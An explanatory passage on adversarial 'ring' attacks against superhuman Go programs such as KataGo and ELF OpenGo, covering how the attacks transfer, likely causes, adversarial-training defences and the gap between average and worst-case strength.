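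### The same adversary against ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other programs. It won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo's final model, which used 80,000 rollouts per move, and 8 of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero's final network, which used up to 40,000.

The adversary is too weak for these figures to be reassuring. In ratings that Wang and colleagues compile from earlier work, GnuGo, an old program ranked 10 to 11 kyu, is about 2,100 Elo points behind an AlphaZero program with 800 rollouts, which implies that GnuGo would win roughly one game in 180,000. The adversary is several ranks weaker than GnuGo and could not plausibly win five games out of 142 by playing ordinary Go, so ELF OpenGo must share at least part of the weakness.

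The figures are much weaker evidence of how badly ELF OpenGo misjudges rings. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies, so its plans could fail whenever ELF OpenGo answered differently. An attack may transfer poorly even between networks from the same training run, since the adversary that beat KataGo's newest network did poorly against a much earlier one. The results also do not show that ELF OpenGo is safer than Leela Zero. With so few wins, the adversary's true win rate against ELF OpenGo could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, and the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance.

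A better test would be to train an adversary against ELF OpenGo itself, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The next best evidence comes from Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, who studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest then available on KGS, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

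Pelrine also beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 rollouts, more than twice as many as it used when the automated adversary won only 6.1% of games. A person can change plans when the opponent plays an unexpected move, so the adversary's low transfer rates are probably due in large part to its rigidity. Wang and colleagues report that other players have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, but do not report how often they succeeded. *Adversarial policies in Go* also names Golaxy as a target.

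ELF OpenGo's final model therefore had a weakness that none of Facebook's tests could have revealed. The 800 ladder positions tested for a problem that Go players already knew about, but nobody knew to collect positions with rings. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in KataGo either, although professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019.

### Counting around a ring

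Wang and colleagues report that David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects the cause is that the network counts the same liberties more than once.

Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only one line further across the board, so a simple way for the network to count a group's liberties is to keep a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties. This works along a chain with two ends. On a ring, the total returns to its starting point and the same liberties are added again, because nothing marks them as already counted. In a network with 80 such layers, the total could travel four times around a ring of 20 stones. If the ring had 3 liberties, the network would count 12, and the group would look safe.

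Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself matters. In one constructed position, they swapped the colours of a few stones to break the ring without changing any liberty count, the best moves or the score. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two boards very differently. The largest differences inside the network were in a few channels around the 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

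This is good evidence that rings cause the error, but it does not prove that the network counts liberties twice. KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, so it may be miscounting something else, such as eyes, the enclosed empty spaces that keep a group alive. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, so counting one eye twice would make a doomed ring look safe.

The hypothesis also depends on how rare rings are. A network could learn a more careful method of counting, but this would hardly improve its predictions if self-play almost never produced a large ring in danger. Researchers have tried both adding rings to the training games, which should help if rarity is the main cause, and using a different kind of network, which should help if the main cause is convolution.

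### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the newest network when the network used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 rollouts, still by capturing rings.

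In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence over a longer period and tried two others. They trained a new adversary against each defended network. The table shows how often the new adversaries won by attacking rings.

| Defended network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 rollouts | At 65,536 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
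| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | – | 78% |

The first two rows come from different adversaries, so they do not show that KataGo became easier to beat. Between the two dates, KataGo's developer added positions from the first adversary's games to the training, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 rollouts dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which formed a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of its games.

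They also found an attack that does not use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture one. The recapture would recreate an earlier position, so the rules forbid it, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 rollouts. After the developer added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, it won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

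In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of these results, KataGo's developer explains why this attack was easier to fix. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search often finds the mistake. Rings are harder to fix because they vary so much. A ring's size, eyes and liberties, the state of the stones inside it and any kos can all change the correct answer. An adversary finds one or two of the many flaws and doesn't need to find the rest, so fixing those leaves many others for the next adversary.

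Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of this process by alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and soon beat it in more than 95% of games. They then trained a new adversary against the improved network. In total, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114. Defending against a known attack thus takes far less compute than finding enough different attacks to train on.

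The nine rounds gave partial protection. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81% of games against the final network at 512 rollouts but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened the network in ordinary games, where it was about 107 Elo points below the undefended KataGo.

To test whether convolution caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until, at 32,768 rollouts, it was about as strong as the best professionals. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 rollouts, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. The retrained version also beat a convolutional network trained for comparison, so it was not just exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

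The transformer's vulnerability counts against convolution as the sole cause. The attack's developers had earlier tried convolutional networks with larger filters, which pass information further in each layer, and saw no improvement. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* cautions that those networks were trained on old KataGo games, in which rings were rare. Rings were also rare in the transformer's self-play games, so it had few examples from which to learn that they need special care. Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play the more likely cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would cope.

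Results from 2025 are more encouraging but come from a weaker test. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Ju and colleagues used 24 games from the original adversary to test the two networks from their ladder experiment. The attack succeeded in 70% of cases against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network, which has some transformer blocks. The mixed network was thus better at both ladders and rings. But the 24 games are a fixed attack, and KataGo's later networks also withstood a fixed attack before losing to retrained adversaries.

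There seems to be no published attack on KataGo's own transformer networks yet. As of late 2026, no published study shows a superhuman Go program withstanding every adversary newly trained against it.

### How rings differ from ladders

Ladders and rings both involve stones spread across the board, and programs that otherwise play superbly misjudge both. Tony Wang, one of the attack's developers, interprets them in an online comment as signs of flaws shared by Go programs that combine convolutional networks with tree search. The transformer result makes the training games a better candidate for the common cause. Strong players avoid bad ladders and rarely build large rings, so their games provide little training signal for learning a general rule about either.

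The resemblance mostly ends there. Ladders are hard because they are long, while KataGo can misjudge a ring over a much shorter sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games that KataGo had lost with 10 million rollouts per move and found that its last chance to save the game came, on average, only about eight moves before the capture. KataGo probably fails because it rates nearly every continuation as an easy win, which gives its search little basis for choosing the one that saves the ring.

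More search helps with both problems. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 rollouts, and gave it more:

| Rollouts | Positions with a winning move, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These positions came from an older adversary that had trained only against shallow searches. The newer one had trained against searches of up to 131,072 rollouts and set deeper traps, in which the last chance to escape came two moves earlier on average. In five positions from its wins against KataGo at 1 million rollouts, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion rollouts. An adversary can make its traps harder in response to the program's search, which does not happen with an ordinary ladder.

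The remedies also differ. Ordinary code can work out most ladders, as KataGo's does, but there is no simple test for a ring, because whether it is captured depends on a fight that may involve several groups. Programmers can also write code only for weaknesses that somebody has already noticed.

Like the later attacks, ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes showed that a program could beat the world's best players while misjudging something a beginner understands. But the ladder mistakes did not show that rings were a problem, or that a novice-level opponent could win almost every game. ELF OpenGo could avoid ladders, whereas the adversary got KataGo to form a ring in game after game.

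### Average strength and the worst case

Ratings and match results measure average strength, the win rate against a particular mix of opponents. A program's worst case, its win rate against the opponent that does best against it, can be much lower. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents, but one opponent in 1,000 uses a ring attack that works 97% of the time. The program still wins 98.9% of its games overall, and no rating list would reveal the problem.

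The attacks support the view that high average strength is a poor guide to worst-case performance. KataGo was far stronger than any human, yet it lost almost every game to a novice-level program. In Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the transformer and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger.

One objection is that the test is unfair, because the adversary played about a million training games against opponents that could not learn from their losses, and nobody can do the same with a human professional. Tseng and colleagues respond by asking whether an ordinary human player, taking over at the critical moment, would avoid the losing mistake. In their ring positions, an amateur could avoid it by capturing the small group inside. People would therefore not make these errors, though an equally long search might find others that they would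 make.

ELF OpenGo was also probably robust enough for ordinary opponents, since it won 20:0 despite its trouble with ladders. For years, KataGo's users knew of no way to exploit rings. Someone who wants a strong practice opponent may never encounter either problem.

That conclusion depends on what the opponents know. Each professional played only five games against ELF OpenGo and so had little opportunity to look for a repeatable mistake. Defences can also make an attack too difficult for most people to use. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game that Pelrine won by hand against KataGo's December 2023 network, which was playing without search, but notes that the method is difficult to learn and demands more precision as the program searches more. The undefended programs were easier targets. The ring attack took more than 2,200 GPU-days to discover, but once the games were public, people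 could learn it and use it against ELF OpenGo without any computing.
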